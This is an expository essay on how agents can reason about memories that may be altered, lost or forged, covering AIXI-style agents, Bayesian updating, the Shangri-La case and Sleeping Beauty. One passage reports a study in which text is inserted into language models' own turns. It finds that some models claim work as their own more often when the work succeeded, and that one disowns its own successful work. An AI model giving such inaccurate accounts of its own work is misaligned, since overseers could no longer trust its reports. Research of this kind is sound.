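An environment can now invert every recorded observation at every step. The agent's real actions are consistent with both the original and the inverted record, the record always has the right length, and the alterations never end. The environment does this without predicting anything, so the agent's unpredictability does not protect it.

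This deception does not harm the agent by its own standards, because the agent acts exactly as it would have with a stable record. A narrower version of Statement 3 might therefore still be true, perhaps one limited to alterations that change what the agent does. The counterexample also does not apply to priors that treat 0 and 1 unequally, and Statement 3 remains unproved for those.

### Can an agent that acts at random check its record?

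Orseau and Ring ask how an agent with a stochastic policy could verify its history, but they leave the question open. It matters because, as they prove, a stochastic policy can earn far more reward than any deterministic one when the environment controls the agent's memory.

If the policy gives some action a probability of zero, finding that action in the record still proves that the record is false. Otherwise the agent has to rely on statistics. For example, an agent that takes its preferred action 90 percent of the time might find that ten of its last twenty recorded actions were not the preferred ones. This sequence is about 27,000 times as probable if someone filled in the actions by tossing a fair coin as it is under the agent's own policy. That gives the agent good reason to suspect the record, but doesn't prove that it is false. An agent that chooses between two actions by tossing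 a fair coin can't learn even this much, because its policy makes every sequence of the same length equally probable.

Statistical tests also fail against an environment that knows the agent's policy. It can draw invented actions with the agent's own probabilities, so the false records have the same statistics as true ones and no test can do better than guess. A false past can therefore be easy to invent even when randomness makes the agent's next action hard to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent's unpredictability seemed to protect it because only one action at each point would pass the test, whereas many would pass if the policy were stochastic.

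Hibbard describes an agent that records whether it chose each action at random, and assumes that the environment has no access to this information. He introduces the label so that the agent can learn what random choice is worth, but the agent could also use it to detect altered memory, by applying the exact test to every action not labeled as random. It would need to keep the labels in trusted memory, because otherwise the environment could label its invented actions as random and so exempt them from the test.

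Newer versions of AIXI model the agent's own actions. Wyeth and Hutter describe Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and joint AIXI, which uses a single universal distribution for both actions and observations. Either could calculate how probable its recorded actions are, which AIXI never does. But Wyeth and Hutter examine how well such agents can learn, not how they could detect tampering. An agent that learns about its policy from its record might also accept a false entry and conclude that its policy produces such actions, whereas an agent that already knew its policy would reject the entry.

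Some experimental evidence comes from language models, which usually choose their words at random from calculated probabilities and then read them back as part of the conversation. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when someone else has written part of their side. The researchers generated 1,527 harmless questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer into the model's reasoning, its reply or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether all the earlier text was its own.

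Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 percent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. The average of its success rates on altered and unaltered text was 55 to 68 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With the strongest prompting the researchers tried, it identified 95 percent of the insertions in its reasoning. The researchers had kept only stable preferences, which made the models' answers to these questions nearly deterministic, so an opposite answer was close to an action the model would never take.

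In controlled comparisons, however, a mismatch in style had more effect than that contradiction on whether models called the text foreign. The mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they went back to their usual answer, which they often did without reporting anything wrong. A more careful forger could remove the clues of style, and some clues had nothing to do with the model's choices. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the inserted messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a reason for its verdict, and its verdicts changed substantially once the researchers removed them.

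The results on programming tasks were even less reliable. Some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of the successful work it had done itself. An agent with a known, deterministic policy would not disown its own work, since the self-consistency test never rejects a true record.

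## What should an agent believe when its memories may be lost or false?

An agent that can't prove its record false must still decide how strongly to believe it. Philosophers discuss this problem mostly for people, but a universal agent follows the rules they debate. Philosophers measure belief by credence, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that obeys the laws of probability, and ask how an agent's credences should change over time.

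### Two rules that assume a growing record

The standard answer is conditionalization. If an agent learns E and nothing more, its new credence in any hypothesis H should equal its old credence in H given E:

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E) = P₀(H and E) / P₀(E)

The agent drops every possibility that E excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1, which is how AIXI learns. In the three-step game with environments A, B and C, seeing a 1 excluded A and raised the agent's credence in B from 2/7 to 2/3.

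Conditionalization can raise a credence to 1 but never lower it from 1. If P₀(H) is 1, the possibilities in which H is false have probability 0, so P₀(H and E) equals P₀(E) and their ratio, P₀(H | E), is 1, whatever E is. The agent also becomes certain of everything it learns, because P₀(E | E) is 1. An agent that strictly followed the rule would therefore remain certain of a fact it had learned, even after forgetting how it learned it.

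A second rule, Reflection, concerns the agent's opinion of its own future credences. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed it in 1984:

P₀(H | P₁(H) = n) = n

An agent that expects to have a certain credence later should have it now. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden gives the example of an unopened envelope with your blood test results. If you know that reading them will make you optimistic about your health, you should already be optimistic.

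Reflection follows from conditionalization if the agent is sure that it will learn which one of several mutually exclusive facts is true, and that it will conditionalize on that fact. Its later credence in H will be n exactly when the true fact is one that gives H a probability of n. Given that one of these facts is true, its present credence in H is an average of numbers that all equal n, so it is also n. The agent should defer to its later self because that self will know everything it knows now, and more.

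### A forgotten dinner

Talbott (1991), in *Two principles of Bayesian epistemology*, gives an everyday counterexample to Reflection. He is eating spaghetti for dinner and is certain of it. He expects that in a year he won't remember this evening and will have to estimate the probability from how often he eats spaghetti. If he eats it one evening in ten, he will then have a credence of 0.1 that he ate it tonight. Reflection implies that he should have a credence of 0.1 now, even though he can see the spaghetti in front of him.

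Conditionalization gives the wrong result a year later. He has learned nothing that counts against his having eaten spaghetti, so under the rule he should still be certain that he did, although he no longer has any idea what he ate.

Several philosophers therefore make an exception to Reflection for agents who expect to lose evidence or become irrational, such as a drinker who expects to overrate his driving later that night. This repairs Reflection well enough, because an agent needn't defer to a future self that knows less. A similar exception to conditionalization is less useful, because the forgetful agent still needs some credence about the dinner.

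### Two roads to Shangri-La

Talbott's diner notices that he doesn't remember, but the traveller in the philosopher Frank Arntzenius's 2003 paper, *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection*, has no gap to notice. A fair coin decides whether he goes to Shangri-La through the mountains or along the sea. If he goes through the mountains, he keeps his memories of them, but if he goes along the sea, the guardians of the city replace his memory of the sea with a memory of the mountains as he enters. He knows about this arrangement in advance, and the coin sends him through the mountains.

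On the road he can see the mountains, so he is certain of his route. Inside the city he remembers them, but he would remember them whichever way he had come:

P(mountains | memory of mountains) = (1/2 · 1) / (1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1) = 1/2

| Actual route | Credence in "mountains" before the toss | On the road | In the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sea | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The traveler's credence that he took the mountain road falls from 1 to 1/2, although his memories are true and unaltered. He has learned nothing that he didn't expect, so conditionalization gives him no reason to change his credence. Reflection also fails, because on the mountain road he knows that his credence will soon be 1/2, yet he is right to stay certain until then.

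The size of the drop depends on how likely the guardians would have been to replace the traveller's memory if the traveller had taken the other road, by the sea. If that probability is r, the traveller's credence once in the city is 1/(1 + r), which is 0.53 when r is 0.9 and 0.99 when r is 0.01.

Some philosophers would let the traveller who came through the mountains stay certain of his route. Timothy Williamson holds that an agent's evidence is what it knows. The mountain traveller might then remember the mountains, and so know his route, while one who came by sea would only seem to remember them. Hedden answers that the mountain traveller no longer knows his route, because he could easily have held the same belief falsely.

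Permitting the traveller to stay certain also creates a practical difficulty. Both routes leave him in the same memory state, so any rule he can follow gives the same credence after either one. His average squared error is 1/2 if he is always certain that he came by the mountains, but 1/4, the lowest possible, if his credence is always 1/2.

The drop in the traveller's credence between the mountain road and the city can't be described as a kind of learning, even by adding further possibilities for him to consider. *Superconditioning* (2024) proves that a change of credence can be represented as conditionalization in a larger space only if it satisfies a generalized form of Reflection. This change doesn't, because the traveller starts at 1 and every credence he might move to is 1/2, so no average of them is 1. The change from before the toss to the city does satisfy the condition, since he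 starts and ends at 1/2, so the failure comes from using his credence on the road as the starting point.

### Is forgetting outside the rules?

One response is to keep the rules unchanged. In *Stopping to Reflect*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004) replied to Arntzenius and disputed that his examples reveal limits of the two principles. The best argument for this position is that conditionalization is a rule for responding to new information, so it doesn't apply when an agent loses information. An agent's errors after forgetting therefore don't show that the rule is wrong, just as a clerk's wrong total after losing a page of figures doesn't show that arithmetic is wrong. The mathematical theory of prediction usually includes this restriction by assuming that whatever is known at one time is also known at every later time.

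Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, denies that rationality requires Reflection, but argues that under suitable conditions it is irrational to carry out a change of credence that violates it. Rationality then requires conditionalization under those conditions, but not universally. On this view, it matters whether the agent brings the change about or merely undergoes it. Talbott's diner merely undergoes it, since he foresees that he will forget but does nothing to make it happen.

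The main objection is that the traveller in the city still needs a credence. A credence of 1/2 seems right and 0.9 seems wrong, so some standard must apply to him. Hedden argues that if conditionalization doesn't cover forgetting, it can't be a complete account of rational changes of belief. It is also odd to call the traveller's case a failure of memory, since his memory of the journey is accurate.

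### Extending conditionalization to lost certainties

Titelbaum (2007), in *Unlearning What You Have Learned*, and at greater length in his 2013 book *Quitting Certainties*, repairs the rule instead. Compare an agent at time t and at a later time u. Let G be everything it has become certain of in between, and L everything it has stopped being certain of. His Generalized Conditionalization requires that

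Pᵤ(H | L) = Pₜ(H | G)

An agent's later credences conditional on the information it has lost should match its earlier credences conditional on the information it has gained. If it has lost nothing, this rule is ordinary conditionalization.

In the three-step game, an agent that has seen a 1 and then a 0 has a credence of 2/3 in B and 1/3 in C. If its first observation then goes blank, comparing its credences just before and just after the loss shows that B must still be twice as probable as C, given that the first observation was a 1. This comparison doesn't determine how much credence A should regain. For that, the agent has to compare its current evidence with what it had at the start of the game. It now has only the second observation, which was bound to be 0 in all three environments, so its credences return to 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. The agent used these same weights when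 it relied only on the legible entries and went left. They are correct only if the blank itself is no clue to what was lost. If only 1s ever faded, the agent could infer from a blank that it had seen a 1.

Shangri-La works the same way. Comparing the traveller's beliefs in the city with his beliefs on the road shows only that he should be certain of the mountains if he supposes that he saw them. The answer of 1/2 comes from comparing his beliefs in the city with those he held before the toss. Titelbaum's rule therefore needs a time before the agent learned what it later forgets. If there was no such time, the agent needs a hypothetical starting point, and the universal prior can serve as one for a universal agent.

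In a review of *Quitting Certainties*, Smith (2013) objects that people forget gradually. In his example, he rolls a six, sees it, and a year later has no memory of the roll. The rule correctly returns his credence in a six from 1 to 1/6. But if he has no other relevant certainties, the rule requires a credence of 1/6 as soon as he is even slightly less than certain. A slow decline through 0.99 and 0.9 therefore counts as irrational.

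A defender can reply that he remains certain of something weaker, such as that he seems to remember a six. But that certainty can fade too, and Smith doubts that every small loss of confidence comes from losing a certainty. A rule by Richard Jeffrey lets credences change without anyone becoming certain of anything, so it can describe a gradual decline, but only one that starts below 1. The objection is weaker for formal agents like AIXI, because their records consist of separate entries that can vanish in a single step.

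Titelbaum also derives a form of Reflection for forgetting. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) adds a similar backward-looking principle to van Fraassen's original. Under the combined principle, an agent defers to its future credences before a change for the better and to its past credences after a change for the worse. The traveller in the city thinks it equally likely that on the road he was certain of the mountains and that he was certain of the sea. His past credence in the mountains was therefore either 1 or 0, and the average is again 1/2. Spohn doesn't explain how to apply the combined principle repeatedly, as an agent that alternately learns and forgets would need to do.

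### Does only the present matter?

Hedden would drop the comparison between times. On his view, which he calls time-slice rationality, what an agent should believe at a given moment depends directly only on its mental state at that moment. The philosopher Sarah Moss has defended a similar position.

In his strongest argument, a teleporter in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and builds two exact copies, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But knowing what evidence the Los Angeles copy has is enough to work out what it should believe about quantum mechanics, without settling that dispute. Conditionalization, however, bases an agent's credences on its own earlier ones, so it makes the answer depend on whether the copy and the original are the same person.

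Hedden proposes instead that an agent's credence in H should always be P(H | E), where E is the agent's total present evidence and P is the one rational prior. As long as evidence only accumulates, this gives the same results as before, because conditioning on one fact and then another is equivalent to conditioning on both at once. When evidence disappears, the agent conditions on what is left, so the traveller gets 1/2 without a special rule for forgetting. *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, a LessWrong post about Arntzenius's cases, likewise argues that they require no departure from conditionalizing on evidence.

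The main objection concerns the prior. Hedden imagines a physicist called Fickle Frank, who changes his interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without new evidence. If more than one prior is rational, Frank could adopt a different one each time without breaking any rule that concerns only the present. Hedden rules this out by claiming that any body of evidence supports exactly one state of belief. He concedes that all attempts to find formal principles that single out the right prior have failed, and holds that the constraints must be partly non-formal. He also mentions a weaker alternative, that it is irrational at any moment to be disposed to abandon one's credences for others. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* argues that the most promising attempts to replace rules about change with rules about the present fail, and sketches a new attempt.

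The universal prior doesn't answer the objection, because it depends on an open choice of universal computer. A designer can choose one and keep it fixed, but the agent's beliefs will then be stable only because of how the designer built the agent.

AIXI already forms its beliefs the way Hedden recommends. At each step it applies a fixed prior to its current record, without using its earlier credences. It goes wrong with an altered record because it conditions on having seen a 0, although its evidence is only that the record reads 0. The traveller would make the same mistake if he conditioned on having crossed the mountains rather than on seeming to remember crossing them. Conditioning on an event is equivalent to conditioning on the memory of it only for an agent that is certain its memory is accurate.

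### What a sure loss shows

The best-known argument for conditionalization is that agents who violate it can fall victim to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees they lose money. In Hedden's example, an agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.75 in H given E. If it learns E, however, its credence in H will become 0.65 instead of 0.75. A bookmaker offers it the first two bets at the outset, and the third only if it learns E. The table gives the agent's gains in dollars.

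| What happens | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E is false | 0 | −5 | – | −5 |
| E and H are true | 25 | 5 | −35 | −5 |
| E is true, H is false | −75 | 5 | 65 | −5 |

Each bet has an expected value of zero given the agent's credences at the time. The bookmaker adds a cent to each offer, which gives the agent a reason to accept both. The agent then loses about five dollars in every case.

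The same bets work against an agent that violates Reflection if we let E be the proposition that the agent's later credence in H will be 0.65 and leave the rest unchanged. But Talbott's diner violates Reflection and seems sensible. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, reports that some philosophers respond by concluding that something is wrong with Dutch books whose bets come at different times, while others look for a difference between the argument for conditionalization and the one for Reflection. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, argues that the important distinction is between Dutch books that reveal incoherence and those that don't.

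Hedden rejects both arguments. He compares the agent's earlier and later selves to the two prisoners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prisoner does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if neither does. Two people can reach that outcome without either being irrational, and he thinks two stages of one person can too. This is hard to accept for an agent that foresees the whole series of bets and has no reason for its change of mind, but much more plausible for an agent that forgets.

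A bookmaker can exploit the traveller to Shangri-La with a ticket that pays $1 if the traveller came through the mountains. On the mountain road, the traveller buys the ticket for 99 cents, then sells it back in the city for 51 cents. On the sea road, he sells the bookmaker the same kind of ticket for 1 cent, then buys it back in the city for 49 cents. He loses 48 cents either way.

To do this, the bookmaker has to know in the city which road the traveller took, or he wouldn't know whether to buy or sell. The traveller no longer has this information. If he understood the scheme, he could infer his route from either the offer itself or a ticket in his pocket.

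A bookmaker can't guarantee himself a profit if he makes the same offer in the city whichever way the traveller came. Before the toss and in the city, the traveller accepts only bets whose gains average at least zero over the two routes. On the road he knows his route, so he accepts only bets that don't lose on it. His total gain therefore averages at least zero over the two routes and can't be negative on both. In the first scheme he is sure to lose because he bets against someone who knows more than he does, which can happen to anyone with consistent beliefs. Forgetting does lose him money, but the loss doesn't show that he is irrational.

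### Can an agent test its memory without relying on it?

The traveller can calculate how much to trust his memory because he remembers the guardians' rules. Most agents have no such rules and would have to test their memory instead. But a test takes time, and the agent has to remember what it was testing and what it found. Someone who checks a memory against her diary has to remember that the diary is hers and, by the end of the page, what she read at the top. Relying on memory is even harder to avoid for Orseau and Ring's agents, because they see nothing but their memory, and a diary would be one more entry in it.

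Bertrand Russell observed in 1921 that it is logically possible for the world to have begun five minutes ago, with people who remembered an unreal past. If two hypotheses give an agent's current memories the same probability, those memories can't change the odds between them. Memories also can't be evidence against the hypothesis that they were forged, if the forgery was certain to produce exactly those memories.

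Agreement between memories is still worth something. Suppose an agent has two records of a digit from 0 to 9. Each is correct with probability r and otherwise shows one of the nine wrong digits at random, independently of the other. If both show a 7, the probability that the digit was 7 is

r² / (r² + (1 − r)²/9)

For r = 0.9 this is 0.9986. For r = 0.1, when a record is no better than a random digit, it is 0.1, the same as before the agent looked. Agreement between records can increase the agent's trust in them only if the agent already had some.

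An agent that is unsure whether r is 0.9 or 0.1 can learn which is more likely by checking whether its two records agree. They agree 81 percent of the time if r is 0.9 and 10 percent of the time if r is 0.1, so agreement makes the odds that the records are reliable about eight times as high. But if a single forger wrote both records, they would always agree. Agreement is therefore good evidence against random damage, but it slightly favours a forger over reliable records.

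So any grounds an agent has for trusting or distrusting its memory rely partly on memory. The traveller's reason for doubting that he crossed the mountains is that he remembers the coin, the guardians and what they do to people who come by the sea. If he distrusted those memories as well, he would have no reason to think that anyone in Shangri-La replaces memories, and so no reason to settle on a credence of 1/2.

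An agent whose memories were all false could use the same reasoning, so the reasoning doesn't prove that memory is reliable. But an agent that starts with no trust in its memory can never gain any, because it would also distrust the results of every test. The agent has to start with some trust, in the form of the weight its prior gives to pasts that leave true records.

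## How can an agent assign probabilities to its own memory state?

A universal agent's prior gives a weight to every environment. But an environment that writes the agent's memory can produce the same memory state after different pasts, or at every step forever. Orseau and Ring therefore describe a modification-aware agent, which does not know what it has done or how many steps have passed. It has only its current memory state, m, and can influence later states only by acting on the environment that writes them.

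### A plan made before the first step

One way to handle this is to choose the whole policy in advance. Let ν be an environment, which may involve chance, and let h be the true history. The agent's memory m is the latest output in h. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σ_ν ρ(ν) · V_ν(π, empty history)

V_ν(π, h) = Σₐ π(a | m) · Σₒ ν(o | h, a) · [ γₜ · u(o) + V_ν(π, hao) ]

The first line averages over environments, weighted by their priors ρ(ν). In the second line, the agent picks action a with a probability that depends only on m, while the environment produces output o with a probability that depends on everything that has happened. This output has utility u(o) and becomes the next memory state.

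AIXI's equation contains a "max" because AIXI picks the best action separately after each history. The modification-aware agent can't do that, since it has to act the same way after any two histories that leave it with the same memory. It maximises once, at the outset, by selecting the policy with the highest V(π). In some environments, every deterministic agent fails, so Orseau and Ring include policies that randomise.

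Neither line contains a probability for m. The calculation follows true histories from the beginning, and the policy specifies what to do whenever m occurs, so the agent never has to judge what its memory is evidence of. The absent-minded driver plans the same way when he works out his best rule in the bar.

Orseau and Ring still find the definition "not very informative". It compares complete policies, each of which covers every memory state the agent could have. An agent with a particular memory m would rather work out which environment it is probably in and choose an action that suits that environment. To do that, it needs to know how likely each environment was to produce m.

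A first guess is that the memory state m has a probability of about 2^(−K(m)), so that simple memories are more probable than complicated ones. These numbers add up to at most 1, as probabilities should. But the agent can't work out which environments are plausible from a single number for m, so the probability is instead built up from each environment's contribution.

### Counting the steps at which a memory occurs

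Orseau and Ring begin with a passive agent, which takes no actions and only watches its memory change. Each environment q is then a program that produces a fixed sequence of memory states. They define

P(m) = Σ_q w_q · (1/Γ) · Σₜ γₜ

where w_q is the prior weight of q, the last sum covers only the steps t at which q produces m, and Γ is the sum of γₜ over all steps. An environment contributes its prior weight multiplied by the discounted share of its steps that show m.

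For example, suppose the discount halves at each step, so the first step has a share of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. Suppose also that only three programs ever produce m.

| Program | Prior weight | Steps that show m | Discounted share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/8 | All | 1 | 1/8 |
| Y | 1/4 | 2, 4, 6, … | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Z | 1/2 | 3 only | 1/8 | 1/16 |

Dividing each contribution by the total gives X a probability of 6/13, Y 4/13 and Z 3/13. X started with the lowest weight but is now the most probable because it always shows m. The agent can do this calculation without knowing the current step.

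The discount is there because X shows m infinitely often, and no probability distribution can give infinitely many steps equal weight. The long-run frequency of m would avoid the infinite sum but fail for an agent with a perfect memory, whose record grows at every step. Each of that agent's memory states occurs exactly once, so its long-run frequency is zero.

Orseau and Ring acknowledge that discounting favours early steps, and they use the agent's horizon function as the discount. That function was introduced to set how much the agent cares about step t, and here it also sets the probability that the current step is t. If each step is weighted 1 percent less than the one before, the agent is 99.996 percent sure, before it consults its memory, that it is in the first 1,000 steps, however long it has lived.

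Orseau and Ring do not discuss the strange effect this has on an agent with a true record. Suppose an honest environment has recorded 100,000 steps. It shows this particular record only once, and with the same 1 percent discount that step has a share of about 2^(−1,457). A second program runs the honest one for 100,000 steps without showing the agent, then shows it the resulting record at every step of its life. This program is perhaps a hundred bits longer, but its share is 1. The agent should therefore give odds of more than 2^1,300 to 1 that its memory is frozen. Each time, it would wrongly predict that its next memory state will be the same as the current one.

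Orseau and Ring also mention the discount 2^(−K(t)), which they describe as the closest possible to a uniform one. It falls slowly enough to remove this problem. The honest environment loses about K(t) bits for showing the record only at step t, but the frozen one needs about as many bits to specify when to stop the private run. The honest environment therefore keeps an advantage equal to the length of the instructions for freezing, no matter how long the record becomes.

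### When the past depends on the policy

An agent that acts faces a further difficulty, because evaluating an action requires predicting what it will do at the next step. It will base that later choice on what probably happened before, which depends on what it would have done in every memory state it might have come from. It would have chosen those earlier actions by the same reasoning, so its policy and its beliefs about the past depend on each other. AIXI avoids this circularity because it knows its past.

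Orseau and Ring escape it by ignoring the agent's policy. They treat every sequence of actions as equally likely and count how many of them would have led to m. If the agent has |A| actions to choose from, there are |A|^t sequences of length t, and the formula becomes

P(m) = Σ_q w_q · Σₜ (γₜ/Γ) · (share of the |A|^t action sequences after which q shows m at step t)

They try it on three environments in which the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The "copycat" environment writes the agent's own actions into its memory, "static" always writes the same string, and "print ones" writes t ones at step t. The table gives each environment's contribution to the probability of a memory of length L, leaving out the constant Γ.

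| Environment | Memory is a random string | Memory is L ones |
|---|---|---|
| Copycat | w_copycat · 2^(−L) · γ_L | w_copycat · 2^(−L) · γ_L |
| Static | about 2^(−L) | about 2^(−K(L)) |
| Print ones | 0 | w_print · γ_L |

With L = 100, only one of the 2^100 possible action sequences makes the copycat write any given string, although its program is short. The static environment writes its string whatever the agent does. If the string is random, the static environment's program has to contain all 100 bits, which gives it about the same factor of 2^(−100). If the string is 100 ones, the program only has to contain the number 100, so the static environment is far more probable than the copycat.

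Orseau and Ring conclude that the copycat has little influence on the probability of a string. They add that the discount 2^(−K(t)) would increase that influence. A program that prints a random string must also specify where the string ends, which takes about K(L) bits. With this discount, the copycat's contribution therefore stays within a constant factor of the static environment's.

The agent assigns a low value to L ones because it ignores its own policy. If it always chooses 1 in the copycat environment, it is certain to have L ones in memory at step L, so the factor should be 1 instead of 2^(−L). If it never chooses 1, the factor should be 0.

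The same error affects ordinary record-keeping environments, which also copy the agent's actions into its memory. Suppose an agent's memory contains "left, 0" a thousand times, and its policy is to go left as long as it sees only 0s. An honest environment that always outputs 0 contributes its weight multiplied by γₜ and by 2^(−1,000), since only one action sequence in 2^1,000 leads to this record. A forging environment that writes "left, 0" at every step, whatever the agent does, contributes its weight multiplied by γₜ alone. The two programs have similar lengths, so the agent becomes practically certain that its true record is a forgery, and it trusts its record less the more regular its behaviour is.

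Averaging also discards the self-consistency test, because the formula gives an honest environment the same factor of 2^(−1,000) whether or not the record contains an action the agent would never have taken.

Despite the regress, the agent doesn't have to accept these losses. A fixed policy determines how likely every past is in every environment, so the reasoning is no longer circular. The agent can then look for a policy that passes the test Aumann, Hart and Perry proposed for the driver.

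For an agent whose discount shrinks by a constant factor at each step, this approach also explains why the horizon function appears in the probability of m. Suppose the agent weights each possible past by the prior, the discount, and that past's probability under its own policy, and values each action by the utility that follows it, discounted from the present. The weighted total for an action is then the rate at which V(π) rises as the agent becomes slightly more likely to take that action in m. So the discounted weights are the right ones for choosing an action, even though they would be absurd as beliefs about the time. The frozen environment, which ruined the agent's predictions, doesn't affect this choice, because the agent's actions have no effect there and it therefore adds the same amount to the value of each one.

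### How many times should Sleeping Beauty count?

Orseau and Ring mention counting only the first occurrence of a memory state in each environment, which would remove the need for the time discount, but they doubt that this would reflect the state's true probability. The choice between counting every occurrence and counting only the first is central to the Sleeping Beauty problem.

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday waking. She knows all this in advance. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes?

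Beauty is a passive agent, so the first formula applies to her. This application is not in Orseau and Ring's paper. The two outcomes of the coin are two environments with a weight of 1/2 each. The memory state "just woken" occurs once after heads and twice after tails. If the discount multiplies each waking by g relative to the one before, counting every occurrence gives

P(heads) = 1/(2 + g)

Philosophers defend two answers, 1/3 and 1/2. The answer is 1/3 when the discounts are nearly equal, because g is then close to 1. Counting only the first occurrence makes both environments contribute equally, so the answer is 1/2.

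With discounting, the first answer can fall anywhere between 1/3 and 1/2. If g = 0.5, Beauty's credence in heads is 0.4. The result also depends on how finely one divides time. With a discount of 1 percent per step, her credence is 0.334 if each waking is one step. If a step instead lasts one second and the wakings are a day apart, Tuesday's waking has almost no weight and her credence is almost exactly 1/2.

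Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, argues that Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/3. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, so "Monday and tails" and "Tuesday and tails" are equally probable. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin after the Monday waking, and an untossed fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. "Monday and heads" is therefore as probable as "Monday and tails", so all three possibilities have a probability of 1/3.

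Orseau and Ring's formula satisfies the first step only if g is 1. It satisfies the second for any discount, since both Monday possibilities occur at the same time and have the same weight.

Elga accepts the odd consequence that Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday even though she already knows it will be 1/3 on Monday. When she wakes on Monday, she has learned nothing that rules out a possible world, and she has lost no information because she hasn't yet taken the drug. Elga regards this as a new kind of counterexample to Reflection, unlike the Shangri-La case, in which the traveller loses information on the way. He explains the change in Beauty's credence by saying that what day it is has become relevant to how the coin landed.

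David Lewis, replying to Elga in 2001, kept Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 because she has gained no relevant evidence. He divided the other 1/2 between the two wakings that follow tails. On his view, if she then learns that it is Monday, she should rule out Tuesday and raise her credence in heads to 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Counting first occurrences avoids this result. The memory state "just woken, and it is Monday" occurs once after heads and once after tails, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. Some philosophers also defend a credence of 1/2 both before and after she learns the day.

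Counting first occurrences has a different weakness, which appears if the wakings aren't exactly alike. Suppose each time Beauty wakes she sees a lamp, whose colour the researchers pick at random from n colours. She wakes and sees red. After heads, the chance that she would ever see red is 1/n. After tails she has two chances, and the probability that at least one of them turns out red is 2/n − 1/n². Her credence in heads is then

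1/(3 − 1/n)

This probability is 1/2 with one colour, 0.4 with two, and 0.334 with a hundred. The lamp's colour is independent of the coin, and she would reason in the same way whatever colour she saw. Defending 1/2 by counting first occurrences therefore requires assuming that the two wakings are identical in every detail. For an agent with a large memory full of incidental details, exact repetition is rare, so both ways of counting give nearly the same probabilities. They give noticeably different probabilities mainly when the memory is small or something resets it.

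### Worlds, times and bets

Halpern, in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, argues that the difficulty in Beauty's case comes from asynchrony, meaning that the agent doesn't know what time it is. Philosophers usually attribute it to forgetting. In his version without the drug, a coin is tossed and the agent waits one round after heads or two after tails, without noticing that time is passing. She forgets nothing, but she still can't tell the one moment after heads from the two after tails, and the same two answers are available. Modification-aware agents are in the same position because they have no access to the step number.

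Halpern distinguishes a run, which is one complete way events could unfold, from a point, which is a moment in a run. Two approaches start with a probability for each run. The first, which he developed with Mark Tuttle, divides each run's probability among the points in it that the agent can't tell apart. The second, which generalises Elga's answer, gives every such point the full probability of its run and then rescales the total to 1. The two agree whenever all the possible runs contain the same number of these points, as they always do if the agent has a clock.

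Counting every occurrence with equal discounts applies Elga's approach to programs instead of coin tosses. Halpern gives an extreme example. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.99, and the researchers wake Beauty once after heads and 9,900 times after tails. She goes to sleep almost certain that the coin will land heads, and wakes with a credence of 0.99 in tails. Orseau and Ring's discount reduces this effect. If each waking counts 1 percent less than the one before, 9,900 wakings count as only about 100, and her credence in tails is about 1/2.

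Halpern also objects to Elga's second step, because learning that it is Monday is a different event from its being Monday. In a version where Beauty sometimes finds out the day, her credence in heads can be 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, but 2/3 when she hasn't learned this and only supposes it. Dividing a run's probability among its points also lets an agent with perfect recall update its beliefs about runs by conditionalization, while Elga's approach does not. Halpern sees this as some further support for 1/2.

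Frequencies don't settle the question, because they depend on whether we count trials or wakings. Over many repetitions, the coin lands heads in half of the trials, but only a third of the wakings follow heads. Betting results depend on the same choice. If Beauty wins a dollar for each correct guess, always guessing tails earns her an average of $1 per trial, and always guessing heads earns 50 cents. If the researchers pay at most one dollar per trial, both strategies earn an average of 50 cents.

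A sure loss also doesn't show which answer is wrong, because Beauty can face one with either credence. Suppose a bookmaker sells her a ticket on Sunday for $15 that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her another for $10 that pays $20 if it landed heads. If her credence in heads is 1/2, she considers all these bets fair, yet she loses $5 however the coin lands. Halpern constructs the reverse case for a Beauty with a credence of 1/3. She pays $15 on Sunday for a ticket that pays $30 on heads, and $20 on waking for one that pays $30 on tails. The second bet counts only once, however often she accepts it, and she again loses $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

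A Beauty who plans on Sunday doesn't lose in either case. She knows how many times each bet will count, so she can calculate V(π) by adding up what each policy earns. The plan leads to the same choices whichever credence she reports when she wakes. A Beauty who decides only after waking needs to count in the way that fits the bet she is offered.

### Is there one correct probability?

Orseau and Ring call the problem of assigning probabilities to memory states "apparently essential yet possibly intractable" and suggest that it may have no perfect, canonical solution. The Sleeping Beauty calculations support this suggestion, because an assignment that is right for one bet is wrong for another, and the idea of a universal prior does not determine which bet to use.

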